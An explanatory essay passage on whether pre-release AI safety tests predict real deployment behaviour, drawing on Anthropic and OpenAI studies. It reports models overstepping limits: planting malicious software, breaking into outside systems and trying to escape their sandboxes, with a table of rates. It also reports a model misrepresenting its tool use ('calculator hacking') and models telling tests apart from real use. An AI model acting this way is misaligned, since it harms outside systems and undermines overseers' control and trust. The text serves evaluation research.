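The earlier tests had broadly identified the kind of failure. Anthropic had already described milder forms of the two main problems, which were recklessness and a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing, but testers had not predicted how severe the failure could become or in what situation that would happen.

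A comparison of two versions of Mythos 5 also gave a weak warning. Only one had trained on early exercises that reward a model for stopping at a legitimate obstacle. The version without them did slightly worse on Anthropic's alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers removing the exercises a mistake. In a later experiment, a copy trained with more of them scored about 2.8 on a 10-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

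The old tests therefore ranked the two versions correctly, as far as anyone can tell. The measured difference was too small to act on because the tests did not include the situations where it mattered most.

### How well do the new tests rank models?

Anthropic has since recreated parts of the incidents in simulation. In one test, it gave a model an exercise with no permitted solution and counted cases of severe harm, such as planting malicious software or breaking into an outside system. Another test used ordinary programming tasks that a model could complete only by probing the limits of its *sandbox*, the closed environment meant to contain it.

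| Model | Severely harmful action in the cybersecurity exercise | Attempted sandbox escape |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Both tests concern recklessness, come from the same company and use the same automated auditing system. Yet the rank correlation between the two columns is zero, so ranking these eight models by one test would not have helped a team predict their ranking on the other. Mythos 5 does badly on both, but Mythos 5.1 has the third-highest rate in the cybersecurity exercise and the lowest in the sandbox test. With only eight models, the true correlation could be well above or below zero.

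The rates are even less suitable as forecasts, because the auditing system tries to provoke bad behaviour and nobody knows how often impossible tasks with unclear permissions come up in real work. The surroundings in the new exercise are also simulated, and the models took severely harmful actions only when they described the situation as at least partly fake, so better simulations might produce very different rates.

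### Tests built from real conversations

A developer can avoid choosing axes by testing a new model on situations that users have already created. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, developed this method at OpenAI. It works in five steps:

1. The team draws a random sample of recent conversations between users and the current model, and removes identifying information.
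2. It cuts each conversation off after a user's message and has the new model write the next response.
3. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Another model labels each response for known kinds, such as lying about the use of tools, and the team records how common each kind is.
5. After release, the team measures the same kinds in real conversations and compares the rates with its forecast.

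A random sample of conversations from deployment includes each situation in roughly its real proportion, so a team can estimate the overall failure rate without listing the axes. Withheld-axis tests don't measure how often each axis varies in use. A tester needs that information to turn results on separate axes into a failure rate, just as the average success of attacks depends on how often people use each attack family.

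The researchers compared their forecasts with OpenAI's existing "Challenging Prompts" tests, which reuse real requests that made earlier models misbehave and cover only forbidden content. In 13 cases, the real rate of one kind of forbidden content changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between models. The forecasts were right about whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of those cases, and the older tests were right in 7, which is close to chance.

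Forecasting the size of the rate was harder. Across 60 combinations of model and misbehaviour, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, and any forecast that captures this will have a high correlation. A fairer test compares the method with a guess that rates will stay the same as the previous model's. For GPT-5.4, the new method came closer than this guess for 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better than the guess's.

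It was more useful for the kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, where it beat the guess in 8 of 11 cases, compared with only 3 of 9 for the others.

The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The error seems to have come mainly from differences between the test environment and the real one. When the team separated the sources of error, the difference between old and new conversations alone never caused an error of more than about a factor of 2.5.

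Calculator hacking is also the only evidence on whether the method can identify a new kind of failure. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the team later found that its audit would have detected it before that model's release. This is encouraging, but the behaviour was fairly common, and the team already knew about it when running the check.

Models are also less likely to recognise the simulated conversations as tests. A separate copy of GPT-5.2, the model that had written the responses, tried to tell tests from real use. It labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of the real ones and at least 98.9% of traditional tests.

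A sample of old conversations will probably miss very rare disasters. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a sample of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of including it. Old conversations also can't show what happens when a new model gets tools or permissions that its predecessor never had. The old data contains no variation along these withheld axes, so a tester has to vary them on purpose.

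### What outsiders can predict

Outside researchers don't have access to private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to share. They tested five OpenAI models and compared the results with the models' real rates of misbehaviour.

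For each kind of misbehaviour, the models' rates in the test were compared with their rates in real use. The average rank correlation was 0.57, so the public data were moderately good at ranking models. They gave only rough forecasts of the rates themselves, with 95% of forecasts falling within a factor of 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the real rate in either direction. If the test gives a rate of 10 in 100,000, the real rate could plausibly be from about 1 to 110 in 100,000.

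The forecasts were much worse for six kinds of misbehaviour that mostly arise when a model uses tools or carries out longer tasks, with errors about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat contains mostly short chats, so tool use is close to a withheld axis here.

Sheahan and Carroll also ranked models from several companies and compared the order with published results from Petri, the auditing tool that stages elaborate situations to provoke serious misbehaviour. For the 11 models in both rankings, the correlation was 0.97. Such a close match is surprising, since one ranking was based on ordinary chats and the other on staged crises. A model's behaviour in everyday conversations may indicate something about how it would behave in a crisis. Alternatively, both scores may mostly reflect general quality, such as following instructions and admitting uncertainty, a possibility the researchers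 take seriously.

If the second explanation is right, language models would follow the pattern Miller and colleagues found for image models, where better models did better almost everywhere. The agreement would then be little evidence about rare and dangerous behaviour. The near-zero agreement between Anthropic's two recklessness tests is a reason to take this possibility seriously, although those tests compared different models on much narrower behaviour.

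### Why a useful test can look useless

Even an excellent test may seem to predict nothing once developers fix the failures it finds, because the failures that remain tend to come from axes nobody tested.

Suppose a system will meet 40 kinds of variation equally often and fails on 12 of them. The developers test 20 kinds, find 6 failures and fix them all. After release, the system fails on the other 6, all among the untested kinds. Testing let the developers halve the number of failures, but comparing the final test results with the failures in use would suggest that the test had predicted none of them.

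Selection among whole systems has a similar effect. Developers tend to release only systems with good scores, which leaves little difference in scores among the released ones. Let r be the correlation between test score and performance in use across all candidates, and let u be the spread of scores among released systems divided by the spread among all candidates. If the relationship is linear and equally noisy throughout, the correlation among released systems is

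r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

With r = 0.8 and u = 0.3, the result is about 0.37. A researcher who could study only released products would think the test was much weaker than it really was.

Choosing test items by past failures adds another distortion. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that one network misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that networks less accurate than that one on ordinary test images scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above that level, each extra point of accuracy on ordinary images brought at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Much of the apparent progress reflected how people had chosen the pictures. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts also come from earlier models' failures, which may be one reason they did so poorly at predicting whether misbehaviour would rise or fall.

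The same will probably happen with Anthropic's new tests. The company has made the recreated incidents a standard part of testing before release, and it will presumably hold back or retrain models that do badly on them. If later models pass and the next serious incident involves something else, that won't show the tests were a waste of time.

But we can't attribute every failed prediction to the selection problem, because a worthless test would produce the same pattern. If the 6 failures that the developers fixed would never have caused problems in deployment, the final results would look just as unrelated to the later failures.

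A developer could tell the two apart by randomly dividing its test axes into two groups. Engineers would see the results for one group and fix the problems they found, while a separate team kept the other results secret until after release. If the system then failed more often in use on the hidden axes where it had tested badly than on those where it had tested well, the tests would have predictive value. The separate team would have to warn the engineers of any dangerous failures at once and record that it had done so, even though this would weaken the experiment.

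Developers can also forecast how the system will behave after all the fixes, as Williams and colleagues did for GPT-5.4. They settled on their predictions before looking at the real rates, although they had updated part of their method after the model's release. With this kind of forecast, failures that the developers have already removed don't count for or against the test.
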